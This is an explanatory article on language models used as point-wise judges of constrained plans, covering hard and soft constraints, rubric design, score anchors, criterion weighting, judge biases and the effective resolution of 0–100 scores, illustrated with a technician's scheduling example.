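# Language models as point-wise judges of constrained plans: rubrics, hard and soft constraints, and grader biases

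## What does it mean for a language model to score a single plan?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade text as well as write it. Researchers call this kind of grading LLM-as-a-judge. Besides essays and customer replies, a model can grade plans, such as a repair crew's schedule, a travel itinerary, or the series of software calls an AI agent would make to carry out a task. Developers use the grades to compare planning systems, to discard bad plans before anyone acts on them, and as rewards for training new planners.

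A *constrained plan* is a plan that must follow stated rules about what happens, when, and with what resources. A *point-wise judge* is a language model that scores one output without comparing it with another. Its prompt contains the task, the plan and a *rubric* (the written criteria and scoring rules), and its output is a number, here from 0 to 100. The rubric can be very short. One prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has one line each for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and an instruction to return a single whole number with no explanation.

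Scoring a plan is different from scoring its outcome, because a sound schedule can fail when a road floods and a bad one can succeed by luck. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the judge of plan quality therefore receives only the user's goal, the available tools and the initial plan, and is instructed not to use anything that happened afterwards. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts passive judges like this one, which only read their prompt, with judges that retrieve documents, inspect files or delegate smaller checks before reaching a verdict. If a plan involves clock times, a passive judge has to do the arithmetic unaided.

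### A technician's day

Suppose a technician has to visit three sites, A, B and C. The visit to A takes 60 minutes and must start between 09:00 and 11:00 inclusive. B takes 90 minutes and must come after A. C takes 60 minutes and must end by 15:00. Travel between any two sites takes 30 minutes. The planner has to output JSON with a site, a start and an end for each entry, as in `{"site": "A", "start": "09:00", "end": "10:00"}`. Lunch gets its own entry. The technician would like 30 minutes for it between 12:00 and 13:30, and would like to finish early.

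The lunch break and the early finish are *soft constraints*, preferences that make a valid plan better or worse. Everything else in the description is a *hard constraint*, a requirement that a plan must meet to be valid. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2024) makes much the same distinction. Its hard constraints concern the correctness of causes, timelines and resources, while its soft constraints concern style, preferences and how much sense a plan makes to the people involved.

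Common hard constraints on plans include schema compliance, feasibility and time ordering. *Schema compliance* means that the plan parses and has the required fields, types and permitted values. *Feasibility* means that someone could carry out the plan given the available time and resources, the travel involved and opening hours. *Time ordering* means that the steps follow any required order and the listed times are chronological.

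Here are three plans for the technician, all of them schema-compliant.

| Plan | Schedule | Finish | Broken hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A 09:00–10:00, B 10:30–12:00, lunch 12:00–12:30, C 13:00–14:00 | 14:00 | None |
| P2 | A 09:00–10:00, B 10:15–11:45, lunch 12:15–12:45, C 12:45–13:45 | 13:45 | Feasibility: 15 minutes for the 30-minute trip from A to B |
| P3 | B 09:00–10:30, A 11:00–12:00, lunch 12:00–12:30, C 13:00–14:00 | 14:00 | Time ordering: B comes before A |

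P2 is invalid because it leaves out 15 minutes of driving, which is also why it finishes earliest, at 13:45. The visits take 210 minutes, the two trips 60 and lunch 30, five hours in total, so a technician who starts at 09:00 and eats lunch cannot finish before 14:00. A judge that rewards an early finish and overlooks the missing driving time will score P2 above P1.

P3 breaks the rule that B must follow A, but this gives it no advantage. Its lunch and finish times match P1's to the minute, every trip has enough time, and A starts at exactly 11:00, which the rule on A's start time allows. A reader who forgets the rule about order would see nothing wrong with the plan.

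Someone has to decide which requirements are hard, and the choice is not always obvious. If the technician's contract guaranteed a lunch break, lunch would become a hard requirement. *SafeRun* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes training plans for runners, allows at most two intense sessions a week, never on consecutive days, and no single run longer than half the week's distance. It treats these limits as hard and an even spread of the load as a preference. But the hard limits come from a coach's rules of thumb, and Chen and colleagues say they may need adjusting for other settings.

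### Scores, comparisons and yes/no verdicts

A number is not the only thing one can ask of a judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguish three formats. In pairwise comparison the judge sees two outputs and picks the better. In direct assessment, which is point-wise scoring under another name, it rates one output on a numeric scale. In rubric-based evaluation it answers yes or no to each *criterion*, a single item in the rubric. (Pombal and colleagues call each such item a rubric.)

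Point-wise scoring gives each plan an absolute score. For example, P1 might get 92 and P2 might get 45. A dispatcher can then send out every plan that scores at least 70 and compare today's plans with last month's. Both uses require the scores to be calibrated, meaning that a 70 represents roughly the same quality every time. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark students' mathematics, lists reward modelling, rubric-based grading and educational feedback as applications that need absolute judgments. A score alone doesn't show what is wrong with a plan, since a 45 could come from a missed lunch or an impossible drive.

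Pairwise comparison ranks P1 above P2 and P3, and ranks P2 and P3 against each other. The format is weak for constrained plans because if P2 and P3 are the only candidates, one of them still wins, and the dispatcher doesn't learn that neither can go out. Comparing every pair also takes 3 calls for three plans and 4,950 for a hundred, though a sorting procedure needs far fewer. A format is comparative if the judge reads both plans, whatever form its output takes. The judge in *TripTailor* (2025) uses a scale out of 5, but it reads two itineraries at once, so its scores are not point-wise.

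Yes/no verdicts produce a list of faults, which contains only travel time for P2 and only order for P3. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether chatbots keep to users' constraints over a long conversation, and at each turn its judge gives a separate yes/no verdict on every constraint then in force. A list of faults is the easiest result to act on, but it shows less about merit, because a valid plan that runs until 15:00 and skips lunch passes every hard criterion, just as P1 does. The verdicts also have to be combined if a single number is needed, and the obvious method, taking the share of criteria met, would give P2 90% on a ten-item list.

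The same model can judge two answers differently when it scores them one at a time than when it compares them directly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of answers one at a time on a 10-point scale. The average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, too small to be significant. When asked to compare the same answers directly, both models still picked winners, and on many questions the winner changed when they were asked again. They probably picked some of those winners only because they had to choose.

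Point-wise scoring has the opposite problem: it often gives two plans the same score. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with the majority vote of three travel experts on each pair of itineraries, drawing on 203 experts in all. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored the plans singly, it agreed with the experts on 43% of pairs if ties counted as errors and 62% if ties were excluded, which implies that it tied about 30% of pairs. When it judged the plans side by side, it agreed on 58%. Single scoring therefore produced more ties, but was no less accurate when it did separate two plans. All these itineraries had already passed checks on format and feasibility, so the result concerns taste rather than fault detection. Neither study covers the models of late 2026.

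### Why not leave it to code?

A few lines of code would reject both P2 and P3. Such code, called a *validator*, checks a constraint deterministically and takes almost no compute. Validators can also do more than pass or fail a plan. The one in *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems with constraints on the order of events, simulates each plan step by step and classifies it as invalid, valid but longer than necessary, or optimal. It can distinguish the last two because the benchmark's software has already found the best possible plan.

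Some requirements, however, depend on meaning. In TripScore, code checks opening hours, chronological order and most of the rest, and a language model rates only matters such as whether an itinerary includes the iconic landmarks and has enough variety. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly for customer-service agents in regulated industries. Code checks whether required steps happened in order and whether the agent had permission to use a tool, while a judge decides whether the agent made the customer a misleading promise. An agent must pass both checks.

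Other requirements are not listed in advance. Qu and colleagues examined more than 300,000 requests that users of their travel-planning service made in a month. Only 22.4% of users ticked items on the detailed checklist of constraints that earlier benchmarks had assumed. Another 39.3% gave little more than a destination and a duration, and 38.3% described what they wanted, such as a Harry Potter trail, in their own words. A validator has no field for a request like that, and it would have none if the customer at site B wrote, "Please avoid the baby's nap, usually just after lunch."

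*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) uses a language model as a judge because language models can interpret open-ended requirements and unstructured data. In the paper's manual review of 50 cases, the human assessment matched the judge's on 41 checks of individual steps and 43 final evaluations. This is encouraging, but with a sample of 50, the true agreement rate for the step checks could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

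Another, less principled reason is that validators take work to write. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also report that language models can write many of the checking functions for a travel-planning task, which weakens this reason. They propose using checkers with guaranteed correctness for hard constraints and letting language models help only with style. They also claim that language models cannot verify plans, but that claim rests on experiments with GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so newer experiments are needed to show how well newer judges detect broken constraints. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) raises a more lasting concern, that a judge that could not have solved the planning problem may be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one.

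SafeRun shows that a judge's score, reported alone, can leave out safety failures. Code verifies the safety rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores from 0 to 100 how well each plan follows the runner's request. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the plans directly, the average score for following instructions was 81.5, but 10.5% of the plans broke a safety rule. When the same model worked through a solver that enforces the rules, every plan was safe and the average was 79.6, a two-point drop that may well be noise.

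### From summaries to plans

The method was first used to score prose. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (March 2023) had GPT-4 score one news summary at a time, using a separate prompt for each quality and, for coherence, a scale from 1 to 5. Across four qualities, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. This was higher than for any earlier automatic measure they tested. They found that the model tended to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties.

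Three months later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) supplied much of the field's vocabulary. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions for chatbots, each with a follow-up. Most have no reference answer, and it would be extremely hard to write a rule-based program to mark the replies. The paper described pairwise comparison, "single answer grading" and a variant in which the judge also gets a reference solution. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues expected single grades to miss subtle differences between answers, and to shift more than comparisons would if the judge model changed.

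Plans got the same treatment in January 2024. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Planning, Creation, Usage*, introduced UltraTool, a benchmark of 5,824 realistic requests in 22 domains, from setting alarms to booking hotels. GPT-4 read one plan at a time, together with the request and a reference plan, and gave it 1 to 10 on each of six dimensions:

- accuracy: the plan serves the user's objective;
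- completeness: it covers every task and constraint in the request;
- executability: its steps are logical and could be carried out in sequence;
- syntactic soundness: its language is grammatical (this is not schema compliance);
- structural rationality: its steps form a well-organised hierarchy;
- efficiency: it is concise and avoids needless complexity.

GPT-4 also gave an overall score directly, rather than calculating it from the other six scores. Huang and colleagues found a high correlation between GPT-4's scores and those of human experts on 140 samples drawn from the results of all 14 tested models.

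Scoring the dimensions separately showed differences that the overall score hid. On the English requests, with scores converted to a scale of 100, plans by the small open model LLaMA2-13B beat GPT-4's own plans on grammar, 89 to 85, but lost overall, 69 to 74. However, UltraTool lists grammar and executability as equals, and GPT-4 judged executability only by reading the text, since the tools were descriptions that nobody could run. More recent work still uses multiple dimensions. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) has eight, scored by three judge models. Under UltraTool's six, P2 could get nearly full marks on five and lose points only for executability, provided that the judge noticed the missing 15 minutes.

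## What goes into a 0–100 scoring rubric?

The judge receives the rubric as part of a longer prompt. A full prompt contains the original request, the facts needed to check the plan, the plan itself, the criteria, the score anchors, an instruction to cite evidence before scoring, and an output format. A *score anchor* describes what a score or band of scores stands for. A judge will return a number even if half of these parts are missing, so omissions are easy to overlook.

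### SafeRun's prompt, part by part

Chen and colleagues print the judge's whole prompt for SafeRun, the system that writes running plans. The prompt gives the judge the role of an expert on running plans, then quotes the runner's request word for word. In one case the runner wants an eight-week plan for a 10-kilometre race, with 50 km a week, five runs a week and one "threshold" session (a sustained hard run) each week. Quoting the request avoids the risk that a summary could drop one of these requirements. The prompt leaves out the runner's age, weight and usual pace, which the planner did receive, so the judge has little basis for deciding whether a plan suits this runner.

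The judge next receives weekly statistics computed by code, including the distance and the number of runs. Without them, it would have to add up 56 daily entries for an eight-week plan. The equivalent for the technician would be a line such as "A to B: 15 minutes available, 30 needed", which would let the judge find the fault in P2 by comparing two numbers instead of calculating them. Code that can compute the gap can also make the comparison, so precomputed facts help most with looser requests, such as "leave me some slack between visits".

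The prompt gives the plan in JSON, then lists five requirements to check: the number of weeks, the weekly distance, the runs per week, the placement of rest days and hard sessions, and "other explicit constraints". The last item leaves the judge to find the remaining requirements in the request. This saves Chen and colleagues from writing a new rubric for every runner, but the judge may check different things on different occasions.

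The output is a JSON object with a true/false verdict, a score from 0 to 100 and a brief explanation, in that order. The prompt has no anchors, no weights and no instruction to cite evidence.

The prompt gave no weights for the requirements, so the judge chose its own when scoring two plans for the 10-kilometre runner. The first plan met every requirement and scored 95. The judge took off points because the plan had no taper, the usual reduction in training before a race, though it acknowledged that the runner had not asked for one. The second plan had the right number of weeks and threshold sessions, but only 35 km and four runs a week, and it scored 20. Equal weights on the four explicit requirements would have given it 50, but the judge called the two missed requirements the most fundamental. That view is defensible, and the better plan did get the higher score, but nothing in the prompt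 would make the judge use the same weights for the next plan.

### Anchors and evidence

Some anchors are little more than names. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a 0–5 scale with six bands: unacceptable, poor, fair, good, very good and excellent. The names give the order of the bands but don't help a judge decide whether a particular plan is fair or good.

Anchors that describe behaviour are more useful. *PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generates plans for programming lessons in which several AI agents teach one learner. Its rubrics describe what earns a 5, a 3 and a 1 on each criterion. For the connections between steps, a plan earns a 5 if every step uses something produced by the steps it depends on, and a 3 if one dependency serves no such purpose. It earns a 1 if two or more dependencies serve no such purpose, if a step depends on one that doesn't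 exist, or if steps depend on each other in a circle. A judge can apply these anchors largely by counting.

In the same work, the prompt for judging personalisation gives conflicting scales. The template specifies ratings from 0 to 1, then a whole number from 1 to 10 in the output, while the rubric that Wen and colleagues append to it uses 1 to 5. Their final metric uses only the 1-to-5 scores, but the judge still has to infer which scale applies where.

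*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) is stricter about evidence. It grades finished computer work rather than plans, but most of its rules carry over. The judge splits the instructions for each required item into three to eight clauses and marks each clause satisfied, partial or false, citing a line from a file, a measured value or something visible in a screenshot. A clause that the judge cannot verify for itself earns no credit, and neither does effort that produced nothing usable. Under these rules, adding the sentence "All travel times checked" would not improve P2's score, because the plan would still have to show 30 minutes between A and B.

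Li and colleagues also forbid rounding up. Each satisfied clause counts as 1 and each partially satisfied clause as 0.5, and an item's score is the sum divided by the total number of clauses. Their anchors place four satisfied clauses out of five between 0.60 and 0.80, even if the work looks nearly complete. The pass mark for a task is 0.80, so a generous 0.90 could turn a borderline case into a clear pass.

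*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to research plans. Its judge may answer yes to a question only if the plan addresses it clearly and explicitly, and must answer no if the plan is vague or only implies the point. Despite these instructions, all five judge models wrongly answered yes more often than they wrongly answered no on 30 plans that people had also graded. About a quarter of GPT-5-mini's yeses were wrong, compared with about 8% of GPT-5's.

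The usual argument for putting evidence before the score is that a model writes its answer piece by piece, so its reasons must come first if they are to inform the score rather than only justify it. Wen and colleagues follow this logic when judging teaching quality by having the judge write up to 80 words citing particular steps before it gives the score.

But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that the opposite order often worked better. Their judges marked answers to medical and scientific questions against yes/no criteria, and giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate method in five of eight settings. They suggest this may be because a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then follows it. Compared with judges that wrote the critique first, the verdict-first judges recognised more of the criteria that an answer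 met but also accepted more that it did not meet. In a constrained plan, accepting a fault is usually the worse mistake. The judges were also small (Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B), and their verdicts counted as correct when they matched the majority of three stronger models. Asking for evidence first is still a sensible default for plans full of clock times, but both orders are worth testing.

The output format should keep the evidence and the verdict for each criterion in separate fields, so that code can add up the scores and a person can find a disputed verdict. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of judging, lets the judge answer "cannot assess". The developer then has to decide how to score that answer. If the criterion is left out of the total, a plan that omits its finish time can score higher than one that states a late finish. Counting the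 answer as zero removes that advantage and matches the WeaveBench rule on unverified claims.

### One score, several dimensions or a checklist

SafeRun's judge gives a single overall score. This takes one call and lets the judge consider things that nobody listed, such as the missing taper, but a reader can't reconstruct the score. Pombal and colleagues tested a version in which the judge reads every criterion but returns only a fraction, such as 2/3, so even with a clear list of criteria, a reader can't tell which one failed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, criticizes overall scores in general for the same reason.

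A second design scores several dimensions separately and combines them with fixed weights:

score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the score on a dimension, converted to a range from 0 to 1, and w is the dimension's weight. Wen and colleagues convert a 1-to-5 score by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, because dividing by 5 would give the worst possible plan 20 points out of 100.

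A weighted average also lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. Wen and colleagues avoided this when selecting plans for their dataset by requiring at least 4 on each of five dimensions as well as a total of at least 22. A plan with four 5s and a 3 would fail despite its total of 23.

The third design is a checklist of atomic yes/no criteria. The formula is the same, with s set to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and code computes the score. Rao and Callison-Burch allow negative weights for specific faults. These penalties reduce the numerator, only positive weights count in the denominator, and the code keeps the result between 0 and 1. A plan that earns every available point but has a fault worth a fifth of the total would score 80 out of 100. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning in finance and law, uses whole-number weights from −10 to 10 and reserves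 8 to 10 for criteria without which an answer fails.

A rubric can also weight questions by accident. *Idea2Plan* calculates the share of yes answers in each of five sections, then averages the five shares. A question is therefore worth 10 points out of 100 in a section of two questions, but only 2 points in a section of ten. That is reasonable if the sections matter equally, but adding a question to a section reduces the weight of the others in it.

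*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, weights each criterion by the judge's confidence. The judge gives each criterion a score and a confidence, both between 0 and 1, and code multiplies the two. The code then divides the sum of these products by the number of criteria, not by the total confidence, so doubt can only lower the result. A fully met criterion with a confidence of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the sum, while an unmet one adds nothing at any confidence. A hesitant judge will therefore give lower results than a confident one, even if they give every criterion the same score.

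Leaving the weights out does not avoid the problem. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) criticises benchmarks that do not test whether a rubric identifies any winner. Suppose that in one plan the technician skips lunch and finishes at 13:30, while in P1 the technician has lunch and finishes at 14:00. A rubric that only lists "lunch" and "early finish" does not determine which plan is better, so the judge has to decide.

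For most constrained plans, a mixture seems best, with yes/no criteria for anything that is either in the plan or not and anchored levels for matters of degree, such as how late the day ends. But the choice of judge may matter more than the rubric's design. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three judges on 80 chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels 60% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51% and Llama-3.1-8B 19%. Removing several of the framework's safeguards at once lowered agreement by at most about 3 percentage points for any judge. They ran each configuration only once, so the small differences may be noise, but the gap between the judges is too large to be noise.

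### Rules for the criteria

A criterion should be atomic, meaning it tests one thing. *Idea2Plan* gives an example of a poor question about analysing the effect of "model scale and attack type", and a better version that splits it in two. If the technician's rubric has the criterion "takes a proper lunch and finishes early", the dispatcher can't tell from a "no" which half failed.

A criterion should also be measurable, so that two people who read the same plan would reach the same verdict. For example, "the last visit ends by 14:00" is measurable, unlike "uses the day efficiently". Patel and colleagues tell their writers to put the expected answer in the criterion. If a geometry problem asks for the length of a side, for example, the criterion should state the correct length, 12 metres, and not just require the answer to work it out. Otherwise the judge has to solve the problem to mark the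 answer.

Planning problems usually have more than one good solution, which limits how far this rule can go. A criterion that fixed lunch at 12:00 would penalise P2 for scheduling it at 12:15, even though either time suits the technician equally well. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues faced the same problem because two sound research plans can use different datasets. Their questions specify a kind of dataset and name particular ones only as examples in brackets, and the judge is instructed not to require those examples.

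Two criteria should not penalise the same fault. According to *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), redundancy inflates the penalty for a single error and distorts the scores. A small change of wording can fix this. Patel and colleagues reject the pair "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob", because the second implies the first, and replace the second with "Larry was the killer". For the technician, "finishes early", "has little idle time" and "makes good use of the day" would all take points off for the same 45-minute gap, so an early finish would count roughly three times, whatever weights the developer assigned.

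Independence is harder to achieve, because criteria can depend on one another without overlapping. "Lunch lasts at least 30 minutes" and "lunch falls between 12:00 and 13:30" test different things, but a plan with no lunch fails both. The developer may want the heavier penalty, but one fault now looks like two, so the number of failed criteria is no longer a fair measure of how much is wrong with a plan.

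Even careful rubrics have criteria that overlap. A GIM puzzle about crossing a river has one criterion for showing how to cross in three trips and another for concluding that three is the minimum, and an answer that meets the first will nearly always meet the second. Li and colleagues describe WeaveBench's eight dimensions as orthogonal, but under their rules a missing item limits the scores for both task completion and final state.

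The list should also be complete. Patel and colleagues ask for criteria from which someone could reconstruct the ideal answer, and suggest 5 to 20 of them. A small set of preferences may need fewer, but if the technician's rubric omitted the lunch criterion, it would give full marks to a plan that skipped lunch.

### Does one verdict colour the next?

Criteria written to be independent may still affect one another when a judge reads them together. Psychologists have known about a similar effect in human raters for about a century. They call it the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to have the judge consider one criterion per call, and Rao and Callison-Burch make separate calls the default.

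*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a model's verdicts when it judges each criterion alone with its verdicts when it judges up to ten in a single call. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of the criteria, but its full set of verdicts matched for only 36% of the conversations. The second figure is lower because every verdict in the set has to match, and if each of ten verdicts has an 11% chance of changing, all ten will stay the same only about 30% of the time. Random variation is not the main cause of the changes, since repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. On scientific answers scored from 0 to 4, agreement between the two methods was 77% for Qwen3-8B and 72% for Qwen3-32B.

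This experiment shows that the other criteria in a call change the verdicts, but not that the separate verdicts are correct. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that separate verdicts are more accurate. Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of their eight settings, again measured against the majority of three stronger models. A criterion's place in the list can also affect its score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the criteria for judging stories and news summaries and found this effect in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift in an average score was 0.80 points.

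It is less clear whether the cause is a halo in the psychologists' sense. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined 12 models that marked essays on several traits, and measured halo as the correlation between trait scores that the quality of the essay does not explain. The average was 0.26, with individual models between 0.15 and 0.49, but the study found no credible evidence that the models had a stronger halo than trained human markers. The estimates also vary with the method of analysis. Those for the same human markers ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another, and the paper treats the question as unresolved.

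Judging each criterion in a separate call is safer than judging them all in one, but with ten criteria and a hundred plans it takes 1,000 calls instead of 100. The comparisons of joint and separate judging used models with no more than 32 billion parameters, and there is no comparable result for the strongest models of late 2026. A developer using one of those models could judge 50 plans both ways and count how many verdicts change.

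### A rubric for the technician's preferences

The technician's two preferences are simple enough for code to score, so a judge's scores for them are easy to check. A free-text request, such as the customer's wish to avoid the baby's nap, would need its own criterion, with anchors and a share of the points.

```
TASK
Score only the two preferences below. Code checks the
format, the travel times and the order of visits separately.

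REQUEST
"I would like 30 minutes for lunch between 12:00 and 13:30,
and I would like to finish early."

FACT
A technician who starts at 09:00 and takes 30 minutes for
lunch cannot finish before 14:00.

PLAN
{plan_json}

LUNCH: minutes of lunch between 12:00 and 13:30
60 points: 30 minutes or more
30 points: 15 to 29 minutes
 0 points: less than 15 minutes, or no lunch

FINISH: end of the last visit
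40 points: 14:00 or earlier
20 points: 14:01 to 14:30
 0 points: after 14:30

A 0–100 scoring rubric can include rules about evidence. For example, the judge must copy the entry that decides each score before giving the points, give 0 if the plan does not show the times, and ignore anything the plan says about its own quality.

OUTPUT (JSON)
lunch_entry, lunch_points, finish_entry, finish_points
```

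Code adds the two numbers. The weights settle what a bare list left open, so a plan that skips lunch to finish at 13:30 scores 40 and P1 scores 100. The right weights depend on what the technician values, so the technician should set them.

P2 gains no extra points by finishing at 13:45, because any finish by 14:00, the earliest time possible with lunch, gets the top level. P2 and P3 still score 100 because they satisfy the technician's preferences perfectly, but the dispatcher can't use either schedule.

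## How much information does a 0–100 scale carry?

The technician's rubric can produce only nine different totals, because each of its two preferences has three levels. A dispatcher who sees an 80 may not realise that 79 and 81 were impossible. A judge that chooses its own number could use all 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, but in practice it uses far fewer.

### Counting the levels

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judge models each evaluate 15,406 chatbot responses to 4,000 prompts in five formats. The three point-wise formats were accept or reject, a 1–5 rating, and a 0–100 score, and their prompts differed only in the final instruction. In the other two formats, the judge compared each response either with one fixed response to the same prompt or with all the other responses to that prompt.

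On the 0–100 scale, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values. Multiples of five made up 75% of the scores from Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, 96% from Qwen3.5-9B and 99.6% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek gave 70% of the responses a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65.

Even a count of 33 to 37 is too generous, because a score that the judge gives once counts as much as a score it gives thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculate an *effective number of levels*, which is one divided by the chance that two random items get the same score:

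effective levels = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p is the share of plans that get a particular score, and p² is the chance that two random plans both get it. Suppose a judge scores a large batch of plans and gives 85 to 40% of them, 75 to 30%, 45 to 20% and 92 to 10%. The chance that two random plans tie is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number of levels is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. If the judge used the four scores equally often, the chance of a tie would be 0.25 and the effective number of levels would be exactly 4.

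The ranges in this table cover the three judges.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Prompts where the chosen response was also GPT-4's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The 0–100 scale has about 20 times as many values as the 1–5 scale, but only 1.7 to 3 times as many effective levels, depending on the judge. Gondara and colleagues also calculate effective levels from Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information. By this measure, the 0–100 scores have 9.1 to 12.4 effective levels, or 3.2 to 3.6 bits per score, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The 1–5 ratings carried about 2 bits each. A judge that used all 101 values equally often would reach 6.7 bits per score.

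These figures measure the variety of the scores, not their quality, and a judge that picked numbers at random would also reach 6.7 bits. Nemotron relied least on multiples of five, but its scores agreed least with the existing GPT-4 scores that the study used as a reference. Comparing every pair of responses gave 14 to 28 effective levels, but the winner was GPT-4's top choice less often than with 0–100 scores, partly because the judges favoured the response in a particular position in the prompt.

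### Choosing the best of several plans

Ties matter most when a dispatcher has several plans for the same day and wants to send out the best one. If two plans share the top score, the choice between them is random. With about four responses per prompt, there was a tie for the top score on 40–47% of prompts with 0–100 scores and on 77–78% with accept-or-reject verdicts. Selecting by 0–100 score also matched GPT-4's top choice most often, whichever model was the judge. Selecting at random would have matched it 36% of the time.

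Some statistics understate the harm from ties. Suppose an expert ranks three plans X, Y and Z, in that order, and the judge accepts X and Y but rejects Z. Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of agreement between rankings, adjusts for the tie and comes to about 0.82, where 1 is perfect. But a dispatcher who chooses between X and Y at random sends out the best plan only half the time. Tau-a, which does not adjust for ties, comes to 0.67. The choice of statistic can reverse a conclusion. With DeepSeek as the judge, accept-or-reject was the best of the five formats by tau-b and the worst by tau-a.

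Ties were even more common in Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, where GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and tied 67% of the pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score. Its choices captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random selection. The answers all came from closely related models, which probably made them harder to separate. Plans from a single planner are also likely to resemble one another, so the dispatcher's problem may be closer to this case.

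GPT-5 could tell many of the tied answers apart. When Landesberg had it compare 7,000 pairs directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. On pairs that had tied under single scoring, its direct choices matched the reference labels 78.5% of the time, so most were not guesses. But in a stricter test that used four candidates and counted tokens, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer on its own.

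The format may matter less when developers use scores to select training data. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 copies of a small model on different selections of the responses, then had four other models evaluate the results. Data selected by a judge beat randomly selected data, but no scoring format beat another according to more than one of the four evaluators. The formats may still differ in quality, because the test couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points in win rate, and accept-or-reject trailed the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons. A training set pools hundreds or thousands of choices, so a few unlucky tie-breaks do little harm. They matter more to the dispatcher, who sends out only one plan.

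### Agreement with people

An earlier study seems to support shorter scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) found that models agreed with people most closely on a 0–5 scale. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 150 items on three scales. The study compared the average human and average model scores using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly in value as well as order. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

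The 0–100 scale was therefore a close second, and the weak result came from 0–10. The best scale also varied with the task. It was 0–100 for rating sentence similarity, 0–10 for answers to MT-Bench questions, and 0–5 for the other four sets of items.

Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. A judge could answer 3.7 out of 5, so the study compared number ranges rather than coarse and fine grades. It gives no reason to think that a few whole-number grades would match human judgments better than 0–100 scores.

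Some measures of agreement, such as the rate of exact matches, also favour short scales, because matches become rarer as the number of options grows, even if the judges are just as good. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests when chatbots should disregard what they remember about a user, three judges gave the same score to 40% of 30 samples on a 5-point scale and to 13% on a 10-point scale. After adjustment for the length of the scale, the spread between the judges was 0.073 on the 5-point scale and 0.088 on the 10-point scale, a much smaller difference.

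Fine resolution and agreement with people are different goals. Suppose a developer rounds every score to the nearest 10. No score moves by more than 5 points, so agreement with experts barely changes across a batch of plans ranging from terrible to excellent. But two good plans that scored 86 and 92 now both score 90, and the dispatcher can't use the scores to choose between them. Conversely, a judge that scored every plan 20 points below the experts would agree with them poorly but still pick the best plan every time.

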